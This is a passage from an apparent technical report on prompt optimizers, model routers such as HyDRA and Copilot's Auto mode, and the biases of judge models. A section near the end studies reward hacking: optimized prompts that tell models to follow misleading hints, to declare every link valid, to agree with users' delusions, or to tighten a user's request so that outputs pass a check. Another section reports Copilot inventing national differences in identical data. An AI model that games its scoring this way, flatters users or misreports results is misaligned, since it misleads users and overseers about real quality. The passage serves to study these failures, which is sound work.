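That looks like a problem with citations, and it wasn't. The optimized prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, despite the instruction to write nothing else. Han and Kim had limited each response to 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and many responses reached the limit before the answer began. An answer that never appears can't contain a citation, so it counted as a violation of every requirement about content. This accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations.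 They then raised the limit to 1,024 tokens and ran the same prompts again:

| | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 200 tokens | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| No readable answer, 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Correct answers, 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable answer, 1,024 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

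The missing answers disappeared, and MIPROv2 went from the worst of the three optimizers to the best. Han and Kim think the visible reasoning made the model more accurate, but they didn't test its effect separately, so their explanation remains a plausible guess. The evidence that the limit caused the missing answers is much stronger, because nothing else changed between the two tests.

This result also complicates the explanation based on format, because accuracy rose even though the winning prompts moved the model away from the format they specified. On the second question-answering task, SQuAD 2.0, every response contained a readable answer even with the lower limit.

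Nobody could have predicted the missing answers from the prompt alone, because the limit is a separate setting. If the insurer's developer lowered the limit to save money, the same prompt that had always returned a queue could start returning half-finished reasoning.

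## How does a router pick a model, and what does its record show?

A prompt optimizer can compare its candidates because somebody has already labelled the examples. A router has to predict which model will be good enough for a new message to the insurer before anyone has sorted the message or any model has answered it. After the chosen model answers, the router usually receives no feedback on whether the prediction was right.

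### Routers and cascades

A cascade sends each message to a cheap model first, checks the answer, and calls a more expensive model only if the answer fails the check. The check may use a judge model, a test program, or the cheap model's own confidence.

Suppose a cheap call costs 1 cent, an expensive one costs 10 cents, and 30% of the insurer's messages need the expensive model. A router that always picked the right model would cost an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 cents per message. A cascade with a perfect, free check would cost 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents, because every message goes to the cheap model first. It would also make 30% of customers wait for two answers in a row. *HyDRA* (Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this delay with its own router, which picks a model before any answer is generated and typically takes 55 milliseconds to do so.

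Cascades and routers leave different evidence. Each time a cascade escalates, the developer gets the message, the cheap model's answer and the failed check, which together flag a suspected failure to investigate. This evidence misses only the wrong answers that passed the check. A router produces one answer per message, with nothing to compare it to. If it sends a flood claim to the cheap model, which files it under cancellations, the log entry looks just like the entry for a correctly sorted message.

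### How HyDRA matches requests to models

HyDRA is the router behind the Auto setting in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. It first estimates what a request needs and then looks for the cheapest model that can supply it. As Garg and colleagues describe it, the process has four steps:

1. A small language model reads the user's latest message, up to 512 tokens (about 380 words), along with seven simple facts, such as whether the message mentions an error or a file. It gives the request four scores from 0 to 1, for reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use.
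2. HyDRA compares these scores with each model's profile, which rates the model on the same four capabilities, and adds up the shortfalls.
3. Every model whose total shortfall is no more than a threshold, τ, is eligible.
4. HyDRA picks the cheapest eligible model that is working normally. If no model is eligible, it picks the one with the smallest shortfall.

For a request that needs rₖ of capability k, and a model m with a rating of cₘₖ, the total is

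shortfall(m) = Σₖ wₖ × max(0, rₖ − cₘₖ)

where wₖ is the weight of that capability. The "max" means that a surplus in one capability can't make up for a deficit in another.

The first row of this table uses the four scores from the paper's mock-up of a screen for developers. The three models are invented, and every weight is 1.

| | Reasoning | Code generation | Debugging | Tool use | Shortfall |
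|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request needs | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.34 | |
| Cheap model | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Middle model | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Expensive model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

With τ at 0.24, only the expensive model is eligible. At 0.64 the request goes to the middle model, and at 1 it goes to the cheap one. Whoever runs the router can change τ at any time without retraining, so the same request with the same four scores can later go to a different model.

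The profiles come from public benchmarks. HyDRA rescales them so that the weakest model in the pool is at the bottom of the range of scores that requests usually get, and the strongest is at the top. An operator can therefore add a model just by editing a file, but the rescaling makes the ratings relative to the pool. The best model in a weak pool would still get the top rating, so a shortfall of zero doesn't mean that the model can handle the request.

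The request scores depend partly on wording. Garg and colleagues took 50 simple English prompts that HyDRA had sent to cheap models and added a sentence claiming the task needed deep reasoning, complex debugging and advanced use of tools. HyDRA then sent 12% of them to a top-tier model. A reviewer who checked 30 prompts with such added sentences judged 28 still suitable for a cheap model.

### What the training comparisons teach

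To train the small language model, Garg and colleagues used requests from Copilot users who had agreed to share their data. A cheap model, GPT-5.4-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-5.3-Codex, both answered the same request. A judge model then gave each answer 1 to 5 points for each capability. It did this twice with the answers in swapped order, in case it favoured whichever came first. The training label for each capability is

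rₖ = max(0, strong model's points − cheap model's points) / 5.

If the strong model gets 4.5 points and the cheap one gets 2, the label is 0.5. If both get 4, the label is 0, and HyDRA learns that the cheap model is enough. But the label is also 0 if both get 1.

A low score therefore means that the stronger model is unlikely to do better, but the cheap model may still fail. Using the score this way is sensible for controlling costs, because it avoids paying more for an equally bad answer. But it makes failures harder for a developer to find in the log, since a trivial request and a hopeless one can have the same four scores.

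Only about a third of the requests were self-contained enough for this comparison. Most of the others depended on code in the user's project and got a default label of 0.8 for every capability, which pushes the router towards stronger models. For projects with public code, Garg and colleagues rebuilt the missing context, which raised the share suitable for comparison to about 45%. The finished dataset has 50,159 labelled requests, and the accuracy of its labels depends on the judge model's marks.

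### What the test results leave out

Garg and colleagues tested HyDRA on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check each solution. The pool had five models, and the savings are relative to always using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Choice of model | Problems solved | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Always Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 0% |
| Always GPT-5.3-Codex | 73.4% | 57.3% |
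| Always GPT-5.4-mini | 69.4% | 78.6% |
| HyDRA, τ = 0.01 | 75.4% | 12.9% |
| HyDRA, τ = 0.24 | 74.0% | 54.1% |
| HyDRA, τ = 0.64 | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Best choice for each problem, with hindsight | 86.2% | not given |

With τ at 0.24, HyDRA cut costs by more than half and solved one fewer problem than Sonnet. But GPT-5.3-Codex alone solved only three fewer than HyDRA and saved slightly more money. On this test, a developer could have gotten nearly all of the benefit by switching to one cheaper model, but would have needed to know which one.

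The last row is more useful to someone looking for hidden failures. At least one of the five models solved 431 of the problems, while HyDRA's picks solved 370. In the 61 cases between those totals, HyDRA picked a model that failed although another succeeded. Every model failed on the remaining 69 problems. Luck accounts for some of the 61, because five attempts are more likely to include a success than one, even if the models are equally good. Garg and colleagues could count these cases only because they had every model's result on every problem. A router in use normally runs one model per request, so developers can't tell from its log which failures a better choice would have avoided.

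The paper's "misroute rate" measures wasted money, as the share of requests that a model cheaper than the chosen one would have solved. HyDRA's rate with τ at 0.24 was 70.2%. Always using GPT-5.4-mini has a misroute rate of 0%, because no model in the pool is cheaper, but it left 153 problems unsolved. A developer who tuned a router to lower this rate would eventually send every request to the cheapest model.

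In another test, the savings came with fewer solved problems. Several routers chose among the same three models. Always using the strongest, GPT-5.2, solved 73.2% of the problems. HyDRA's cautious setting solved 70.8%, a statistically significant drop, and cost 16.2% less. The model router that Microsoft sells to other developers solved 59.6% on its balanced setting and cost 66.2% less. Always using the weakest model, GPT-5-mini, solved 57.4% and cost 90.1% less. HyDRA's developers, who also work at Microsoft, ran this comparison.

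A judge model graded answers to 8,040 real Copilot requests in 16 languages. HyDRA reached 80.6% of the success rate that perfect model choices would have achieved, compared with 77.4% for always using GPT-5.4-mini and 83.4% for always using GPT-5.3-Codex. It cost about twice as much as GPT-5.4-mini and two thirds as much as GPT-5.3-Codex. Garg and colleagues attributed 40% of the 50 largest quality losses to requests with an unclear aim, 35% to hidden complexity and 25% to noisy labels.

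A router that reads only the message will have trouble detecting hidden complexity. "Why does this test fail?" is a short, simple question, but the answer may depend on thousands of lines of code that HyDRA never receives. The insurer would have the same trouble with a customer who writes only "As discussed on the phone, please go ahead."

Garg and colleagues also ran a two-week trial in Copilot, with close to a million users on HyDRA and about as many on the previous system. With HyDRA, the median time to complete a response fell by 6.4%, the cost of each model request by 2.3% and the error rate per turn by 17.7%. The paper presents the error rate as a sign of reliability, so the rate probably counts requests that failed to run, not answers with wrong code. Users also started 1.7% more turns, which could reflect greater engagement, as the paper concludes, or users asking again because the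 first answer was wrong.

A few measures in the trial got slightly worse. Garg and colleagues investigated and blamed problems in the agent, such as wrong edits and invented file paths, rather than the choice of model. They may be right, but a model too weak for a task will also make wrong edits. To tell the two causes apart, someone would have to rerun the same requests on a stronger model.

### One choice for a long conversation

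HyDRA doesn't choose a model again for every message. In a long conversation, the model needs all the earlier text each time, and providers charge 90% less for text that the same model has recently processed and cached. Switching models loses that discount.

Suppose a conversation has grown to 50,000 tokens. With the cache, rereading it on the current model costs as much as 5,000 new tokens. A model priced at a fifth as much would have to read all 50,000 tokens without a discount, which would cost as much as 10,000 new tokens on the current model. Switching would double the cost of reading the conversation for that turn.

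Garg and colleagues therefore let HyDRA choose a model at only three points: on the first message, after the user asks Copilot to condense the conversation, and after Copilot condenses it in the background. A developer might first ask what a file does, which goes to a cheap model, and ten messages later ask for a repair to the payment system, which the same cheap model will handle. Garg and colleagues list this among HyDRA's limitations. The scores behind the choice also describe only the question about the file, so they don't help explain a bad repair.

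LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many models through one interface, came to the opposite conclusion about sticking with one model. It turned off the equivalent feature by default after finding that it lowered quality without saving money. LiteLLM's router can also use an LLM to classify messages. Giving that LLM three earlier turns of the conversation raised its accuracy on follow-up messages from 14% to 78%, by the company's own measurements.

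Context seems to matter less for HyDRA. In a small test of 239 requests, adding the assistant's last response raised the paper's quality measure from 96.7% to 97.4%, and adding the full history lowered it to 95.4%. The version in the paper reads only the current message. GitHub's *Getting more from each token*, written for Copilot users, mentions training on complete conversations for messages that depend on context, so it may describe a different version.

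### What Copilot's Auto mode discloses

Auto initially chose a model without considering the content of the request. Nikolic (2025), in *Introducing auto model selection (preview)*, said the choice was based on "current capacity and performance" and promised faster responses, less rate limiting and a 10% discount. Two weeks later, GitHub's *Auto model selection is now in VS Code* (2025) extended the preview to companies and said that Auto "optimizes for model availability". GitHub gave the same rule when Auto left preview in December 2025. Under this rule, two users with very different tasks could get the same model because it was available.

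In May 2026, Auto in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, began to also consider how much reasoning, coding, debugging and tool use a task required, according to GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code*. GitHub's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026) reports that Copilot's command-line version did the same by July.

For a while, Copilot's rule for choosing a model depended on where a developer was working. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* lists task-based choice only for VS Code. For several other editors and GitHub's website, it lists choice by reliability and availability. But GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) includes the request's complexity among the factors on the website. A developer who reviews old results therefore needs to know the date and the program, as well as whether Auto was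 on.

Auto has always shown which model answered. In Copilot's chat window, the name appears when the user hovers over the response, and the command-line version prints it in the terminal. A user can notice, for instance, that three bad answers in a row came from the same model, but can't see why Auto picked it. Garg and colleagues built a screen that shows the four scores next to the model's name, but at the time of their paper it was only an internal prototype.

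A developer who suspects the chosen model is at fault can usually select another and ask again. Developers on Copilot's Free and Student plans can't, because Auto became their only option in June 2026 (GitHub, *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans*, 2026). Auto may also give users on individual plans what GitHub calls evaluation models, unless they turn these off (GitHub, *Evaluation models in auto for individual plans*, 2026).

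### Michelin's 644 routing records

The command-line version logs more detail than it displays on screen. Masseboeuf (2026), in *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default*, describes three days of tests at the tyre company Michelin, which had the newer, task-based Auto. He made about 700 requests, and 644 left a routing record.

The first record, from a trivial question, contains scores for the request of 0.159 for reasoning, 0.024 for code generation, 0.0035 for tool use and 0.0026 for debugging. It also includes the chosen model, MAI-Code-Flash, and the time the process took, 207 milliseconds. The lists of candidate and available models contain only that model, although Michelin had enabled eleven.

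GitHub's software also defines fields for a confidence value, a "reasoning bucket" and an override that keeps the current model, but none of them appeared in any record. The confidence value might not have helped much. In the algorithm that Garg and colleagues published, "routing confidence" is the largest of the four scores, so a high value would indicate a demanding request, not a router that is likely to be right. If the missing field was meant to hold the same number, anyone can calculate it from the record.

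Masseboeuf considers the four scores and the model's name enough to study how Auto chooses. He sent the same sentences repeatedly, changing one thing at a time, to see what affected the scores and which model Auto picked. He reports that the reasoning score sets the price band from which Auto picks. In the published version of HyDRA, all four scores contribute to a single shortfall, so Michelin's version may work differently. An outsider could discover this only by experiment.

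He also reports that Auto used six of the eleven enabled models and none of the sixteen that Michelin had disabled. GitHub's documentation describes an emergency fallback to a fixed model that a company may not have enabled, but all 644 records show that the fallback wasn't used.

To find out whether the answers were right, Masseboeuf needed evidence from outside the log. He wrote six small tasks with scripts to check the results, including a server error, a memory leak and a security flaw. He ran each task three times on Auto, three times on GPT-5.6 Luna and three times on Sonnet 5, which makes 54 runs. The tests show where each kind of information has to come from:

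| Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Which model answered? | routing record |
| What scores did the request get? | routing record |
| How confident was the router? | field defined but never filled in |
| Which models had the company enabled? | company settings |
| Did the code work? | separate test scripts |
| Would another model have done better? | repeated runs on fixed models |

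Eighteen runs per option can reveal only large differences. Even if all 18 runs on Auto had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 15%. The six tasks also don't represent everything Michelin's programmers do.

Michelin then changed the default for new chats from Auto to Luna, one of the two cheapest models in its catalogue. A company may choose a fixed model because it is cheap or predictable, so this change alone isn't evidence that Auto gave more wrong answers. GitHub has since added three tiers to Auto that let users set the balance of cost and quality, and Masseboeuf's measurements don't cover these tiers.

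### Invented differences in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft Copilot, an assistant for office work, is a different product from GitHub Copilot but also has an Auto mode. In *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, published in May 2026, Kucharski tested Microsoft Copilot on data with a known answer. He generated 2,000 written responses about emotions and labelled them "UK", labelled a copy of each "US", shuffled all 4,000 together and asked how the two countries differed. Copilot described differences in tone, intensity and wording, though the two sets of responses were identical.

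He repeated the test with 200 statements about careers, using the same statements for each of five countries. Copilot reported that Italians were three times as likely as the British to want a career in the arts, and that Americans were 1.5 times as focused on business as the French. It had also run a keyword count during the analysis, which gave identical results for every country, but it still presented different figures for each.

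These were serious failures, and a user with real survey data would have had little reason to suspect them. But they don't show that the router was at fault. The chance of a failure in Auto mode is

P(failure) = Σₘ P(Auto picks model m) × P(model m fails).

Kucharski's test shows that failures happen, but not whether Auto's choice of model caused them. Auto may have passed over a model that would have succeeded, or every model available to it may have failed often. To tell which, someone would have to record which model Auto picked, then run the same file and question several times on each available model.

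The Decoder's *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default* comes closer to such a comparison. In a repeat of the careers test, Copilot in Auto mode again invented national differences. One of Copilot's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, identified the duplicates when selected manually. The Decoder calls Auto mode "the main culprit", and its test suggests that Auto failed to use a better available model.

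However, Google's fast Gemini Flash 3.5 model also answered with national stereotypes, so the problem isn't limited to Copilot's Auto mode. Gemini, too, detected the duplicates after a manual switch to a thinking model. ChatGPT and Claude gave their successful answers after writing and running a program to analyse the file. Whether a model can run such a program, and whether it does, may therefore matter as much as which model answers.

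The question itself may also contribute, because Kucharski asked how the groups differed, which assumes that they do. Frailey (2026), in *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, reran the test with the country names replaced and still got differences that weren't in the data, so national stereotypes can't be the whole explanation.

Kucharski warns against concluding afterwards that another model would obviously have done better, and recommends writing down a prediction before trying one. He adds that a program can spot exact copies but is less help with real responses, where people express the same idea in different words. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Adds New AI Models and Auto-Routing* (Quickenden, 2026) describes a September update, released after his test, that added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, so his result may not hold for the current version.

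### Published trade-offs

A vendor can at least tell customers in advance how much success they give up for a lower price. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, offers a router for LLM requests. *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) explains that a classifier on Cloudflare's network weighs expected quality against cost. According to InfoQ, the classifier scores each request's complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. Scoring the stakes could help the insurer, since misfiling a short injury report may be costly even when the report is easy to sort.

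In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten percentage points lower than Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost. A customer can use this result to decide whether the router is worth it. For every 100 requests, the customer saves about 67 times the price of one Opus request and gets ten more failures. That is a saving of about 6.7 times the price of an Opus request per extra failure, or 20 cents if an Opus request costs 3 cents. The insurer would lose money if a claims handler had to spend even a few minutes on each extra misfiled message.

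That calculation assumes that the insurer's messages resemble the requests in Cloudflare's test, and that all failures are equally serious. The ten points are also a net figure, like a change in accuracy between two prompts, and they don't show which kinds of request the router fails on.

LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* openly reports that both versions of one of the company's routers sent most prompts to a mid-priced model that didn't offer a useful balance of cost and quality. That model also cost more than its list price suggested, because it generated 981,308 reasoning tokens, compared with 581,883 for the most expensive model. LiteLLM advises developers to measure every model on their own traffic before they tune a router. To report savings, it has also added a screen that compares the cost of routed requests with the cost of sending everything to a top model. A developer can calculate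 those savings from prices and usage alone, but reporting lost quality would require somebody to grade the answers.

Outside testers can do some of that grading. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) released Copilot Fusion, which combines Auto's model selection with a system that coordinates several models. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models to balance performance* (2026) tested it on three sets of programming tasks. Fusion's average score was two points below that of Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and it cost $5.59 per task compared with $11.42. Fusion came first on Terminal-Bench with 71, but on FrontierCode it scored 51, five points below Opus, so a team whose work resembles FrontierCode would give up more than the average suggests.

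## What happens when the scores used for selection are wrong?

Each of the insurer's 50 messages was labeled with the correct queue, so a program could check each output. Many applications have no such labels. If the insurer also wants an LLM to draft replies to customers, somebody has to decide which drafts are good, and paying staff to read thousands of them is expensive. Developers often use a judge model to score the drafts instead. The selection process then picks the prompt with the highest score, whatever the reason for that score.

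A prompt's measured score has three parts:

measured score = true quality + judge's bias + noise

A judge's bias for a prompt is the average amount by which it overrates or underrates that prompt's outputs. Adding messages to the selection set reduces the noise in the scores but not the bias. If the bias is the same for every prompt, it doesn't change the ranking. But the ranking can be wrong if the judge favors one prompt's outputs for an irrelevant reason, such as their length.

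Suppose prompt A produces short replies, of which 80% are correct, and prompt B produces long ones, of which 74% are correct. The judge passes 90% of A's correct replies and 10% of its wrong ones. Because it is easily impressed by length, it passes 95% of B's correct replies and 40% of its wrong ones. The expected scores are:

- A: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 74.0%
- B: 0.74 × 0.95 + 0.26 × 0.40 = 80.7%

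If the developer tests each prompt on a separate set of 50 messages, they wrongly pick B about 79% of the time. With 500 messages per prompt, that rises to more than 99%.

LLM judges differ in their biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five and found that three preferred longer answers even when the extra text was filler. Claude leaned slightly towards shorter answers, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, including length, and found that even strong judges were highly susceptible to several. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), judges also reward a confident tone when the content is wrong. An optimizer can make answers sound confident by adding one sentence to a prompt, which is much easier than making them more accurate.

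### One judge, two exams

*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) measured how inaccurate a judge's scores can be. The study sent 51,689 requests to four sizes of Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, for a total of 206,756 request-model pairs. The requests included general exam questions (MMLU), medical exam questions (MedQA), programming problems, written instructions and real conversations. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2, and only a 2 ("correct and complete") counted as a pass.

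MMLU and MedQA are multiple-choice tests, so a program could also extract the letter that each model chose and compare it with the answer key:

| Model | MMLU, judge | MMLU, answer key | MedQA, judge | MedQA, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.4% | 53.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| 4B | 47.3% | 62.1% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 26B | 54.5% | 77.0% | 84.4% | 78.4% |
| 31B | 58.3% | 82.1% | 88.8% | 83.3% |

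The judge's scores were too low on MMLU, especially for the larger models, and too high for the two largest models on MedQA. As a result, the judge underestimated the benefit of a bigger model on MMLU and overestimated it on MedQA. Moving from the smallest model to the largest gained 15.9 points on MMLU according to the judge, compared with 28.9 according to the answer key. On MedQA, the gains were 50.7 and 40.4 points. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct a judge that errs in opposite directions on two similar tests.

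Part of the gap on MMLU comes from the length limit. Garg and Sagtani allowed 256 tokens (about 190 words) per answer on MMLU and 512 on MedQA, and 65% of the MMLU answers and 57% of the MedQA answers reached the limit. The judge usually gave an unfinished answer 0 or 1, even if the model had already identified the right option. Its instructions made low scores reasonable for incomplete answers. Han and Kim showed the effect of their own limit by raising it and rerunning the same prompts. Without a similar rerun of Garg and Sagtani's experiment, nobody can tell how much of the MMLU gap comes from the limit and how much from the judge's preferences.

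The answer-key percentages are also flawed, because they leave out answers with no readable letter. On MMLU, 12.4% of the smallest model's answers and 5.4% of the largest's had no readable letter, mostly because they were unfinished. If we count these answers as wrong, the smallest model's accuracy falls to 46.6% and the largest's to 77.7%. The judge's mark is then only about 4 points too low for the smallest model, but still about 19 points too low for the largest.

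The judge passed too many answers on MedQA, and unfinished answers can't explain why. Garg and Sagtani attribute this to the larger models' confident, well-structured medical prose, which earned a score of 2 even when the final answer letter was wrong. Their explanation fits the figures, but a direct test would have the judge mark the same answers rewritten in a plainer style.

The choice of judge may also have contributed to the errors. The judge was the 26B model with its reasoning mode turned on, so it was marking its own answers as well as those of other Gemma models. It overrated its own MedQA answers by 5.9 points, but it overrated the 31B model's by almost as much, and it underrated its own MMLU answers by 22.6 points. A simple preference for its own answers wouldn't produce that pattern. It could still favour or penalize the whole Gemma family, and Garg and Sagtani recommend using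 a judge from a different family. When they added Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the judge passed the 8B Llama's answers to 65.5% of MMLU questions, 7 points more than the 31B Gemma's. They don't report how the Llama scored against the answer key, but a developer who relied on the judge would have picked it over the 31B Gemma, which answered about four in five questions correctly.

The judge's marks also suggested that 17.0% of the requests were too hard for all four Gemma models. A developer might stop trying to improve results on such requests. But when Garg and Sagtani gave a sample of them to a model from DeepSeek, it solved 46.7% of the MMLU questions and 36.2% of the MedQA questions. On MedQA the judge erred in the other direction, marking only 3.0% of the questions as unsolved, while the paper puts the share at about 16.7%. But the paper's figure is the largest model's error rate, and the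 smaller models may have answered some of those questions correctly.

### Routers that always pick the smallest model

Garg and Sagtani then trained routers on the judge's scores. They labeled each request with the smallest model that the judge had given a 2. For 79.3% of the 12,000 written instructions used for training, that label was the smallest of the four models.

Two of the routers used simple features of the request, such as its length and punctuation. The third was a small language model that read the full text. On 3,000 test instructions, the three routers picked the labelled model 79.27%, 79.30% and 79.40% of the time. Always picking the smallest model would score 79.3%, and the trained routers did almost exactly that. Two of them never correctly picked a larger model. This tendency to send nearly every request to the same model is called routing collapse.

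To find the cause, Garg and Sagtani shuffled the labels so they were unrelated to the requests, then retrained a router. It scored 79.30%. They got the same result when they replaced the features with random numbers. An accuracy of 79% on this task is therefore no evidence that a router has learned anything about the requests.

The router collapses because it is trained to match as many labels as possible. Suppose a long request raises the chance that a larger model is needed from 21% to 40%. The smallest model is still the better guess, so the router picks it. When Garg and Sagtani gave the rarer labels more weight, the router used all four models, but its accuracy fell to 41.6%. It chose the smallest model in 47.1% of the cases where that was the right choice, and the largest in 54.8%. For the two models in between, the figures were 13.3% and 9.3%, from smaller to larger. Garg and Sagtani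 conclude that a router can learn the task. However, the four figures average 31%, and random guessing would average 25%, so the simple features carry little information.

On MedQA, the collapsed router's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 39.2%. The router had not changed its behavior, but the smallest model is good enough for far fewer medical questions. According to the answer key, always using the smallest model gets 42.9% of MedQA right, and always using the largest gets 83.3%. One question asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy needed. The router sent it to the smallest model, which answered "D. Rickets", the disease that the supplement prevents. Both larger models that the paper mentions answered correctly.

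Garg and Sagtani argue that the judge's errors made the collapse worse, and such errors could have that effect. If a small model gets 50 of 100 messages right and a large model gets another 40 right, the small model should get 50 of the 90 labels, or 56%. If the judge wrongly fails half of the large model's 40 successes, those 20 messages count as unsolved and get no label, and the small model's share rises to 50 of 70, or 71%.

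Garg and Sagtani's experiment doesn't show this happening, however. The routers trained only on the written instructions, which have no answer key, so nobody knows how accurate those labels were. The errors measured on MMLU and MedQA were not in the training data. The controls show that lopsided labels are enough to cause a collapse even if every score is correct.

### Routers that always pick the most expensive model

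Lai and Ye (2026), in *When Routing Collapses*, found routers collapsing in the opposite direction. They used RouterBench, a collection of requests with recorded answers and costs from 11 models. As they raised the amount a router could spend on each request, the share of requests sent to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model, rose to nearly 100%. A perfect router would have sent GPT-4 fewer than 20% of the requests.

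These routers predict a quality score for every model, rule out the models that cost too much, and pick the model with the highest score among the rest. On 94.9% of the requests, the two best models were equally good, so the router should have picked the cheaper one. But predicted scores are almost never exactly equal, so a router that predicts 0.801 for GPT-4 and 0.800 for an equally good cheap model will pick GPT-4, which costs more and gives no better answer. The collapse also appeared when Lai and Ye tested routers on the requests used to train them, so unfamiliar requests weren't the cause.

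Lai and Ye first blamed small prediction errors, which can easily reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. But random errors should favour the cheaper model as often as the expensive one. In a revised version of the paper, *When LLM Routers Overpay*, they and a third author examined why routers preferred the expensive model. They split each predicted score into the model's average score over all requests and a part specific to the request at hand. One kind of router, which predicts scores by regression, preferred the more expensive model in 97.6% of the comparisons. With only the averages, the figure was 98.6%, and with only the request-specific parts it was 46.0%. The router had mostly learned that GPT-4 is better on average, so it also gave GPT-4 a higher score on requests that a cheap model could handle.

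The same data can produce either kind of collapse. Suppose the insurer's cheap model sorts 80% of messages correctly. The expensive model gets all of those right and another 10%, and neither model can sort the rest. A router that can't tell from the text which messages are hard has only these overall figures to go on:

| What the router predicts | Cheap model | Expensive model | Its choice | Messages misfiled |
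|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest model that gets the message right | 80% of messages | 10% of messages | always cheap | 20% |
| Each model's chance of being right | 0.80 | 0.90 | always expensive | 10% |

One collapse leaves the insurer with misfiled messages, and the other with higher bills. Lai and Ye's measurements fit this account. A router trained to predict the winning model, as in the first row, preferred the more expensive model only 53.0% of the time.

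A developer can detect either collapse by counting how often each model appears in the log. The counts don't show whether the collapse does harm, since one model may be the best choice for nearly everything.

Lai and Ye built EquiRouter, a router that learns to rank the cheaper of two equally good models higher. On RouterBench, it matched the strongest model's average quality at 89% of that model's cost, compared with 98% for the best existing router.

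### Optimizing against a flawed metric

A faulty metric does more damage when an optimizer uses it to choose prompts, since a long search may find one that scores well because of the fault.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an extreme case from an early prototype. One LLM rated code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability, and a second LLM rewrote the first one's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced all the rating criteria with a placeholder. The first LLM then returned text that contained no ratings, and the scoring program filled in a 3 for every quality. A constant 3 was closer to the experts' average than the original ratings, which were mostly 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken instructions. Anyone who read the new instructions would have seen the problem,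 but the improved score hid it. This is one engineer's account, so we can't tell from it how often such failures happen.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the metric rewarded the model for following the hint. In the second, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list possible weaknesses in its chain. The judge read the whole response, so a model that admitted a weak link risked losing points for it. In the third, the metric rewarded the model for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI.

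GEPA generally raised the measured score and lowered the true one. For the questions with hints, the true score was an exact count of right answers. For the other tasks, Biddulph and Carroll measured it with additional judge models, which in the word task graded the chain with the commentary removed. Two people each labelled 120 cases to check the judges that detected the exploits, and the judges agreed with 88% of their labels.

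The winning prompts usually described the trick openly, for example by telling the model to assert that every link in the chain was valid. When Biddulph and Carroll had an LLM delete such instructions, the measured score fell and the true score rose. Models that learned the same tricks through training mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning, so a prompt optimizer can leave better evidence of this kind of failure than training does.

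Two things limit what this shows about ordinary use. First, in the main runs, Biddulph and Carroll told the model that wrote the prompts to look for exploits, because it otherwise seemed unlikely to suggest them. Second, a prompt needn't mention a fault that the model already has. In an earlier version of the word task, the model rarely criticized itself whatever the prompt said, so the optimized prompts didn't need to discourage self-criticism, and a developer who read them would have found nothing wrong.

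Optimizers can exploit exact tests as well. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) used optimizers to rewrite requests whose outputs a program can check. One optimizer, TextGrad, changed a request for "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Outputs from the new prompt pass the check more reliably, but the prompt adds a restriction the user never asked for. A judge model flagged tricks of this kind in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from the paper's own optimizer, also called PrefPO. It also flagged 13% of the original requests, which no optimizer had changed, so these rates are only rough.

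### Judges that chose well

An imperfect judge can still pick good prompts. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) had a model choose between prompts by comparing their outputs two at a time, without seeing the right answers. When they tested the winning prompts against answer keys on 16 reasoning tasks, their method was the most accurate of the methods that use no labels on 13. On Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is lying, accuracy rose from 76.6% without a special prompt to 94.2%.

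The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, did well where it could recognize a right answer. When two prompts led to different answers on Web of Lies, it picked the right one 85% of the time. On a task about geometric shapes, the figure was only 59%, and the prompt it chose scored 11.4 points lower on the test than one chosen with labels. More comparisons didn't help. In an experiment with 20 fixed prompts, a perfect judge found the best one by the fourth round, while the prompt Llama ranked first was actually between sixth and eighth best throughout. Random errors should have gradually cancelled out, so Llama was probably making the same mistakes repeatedly. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the judge's accuracy on the shapes task from 59% to 87% and led to better prompts.

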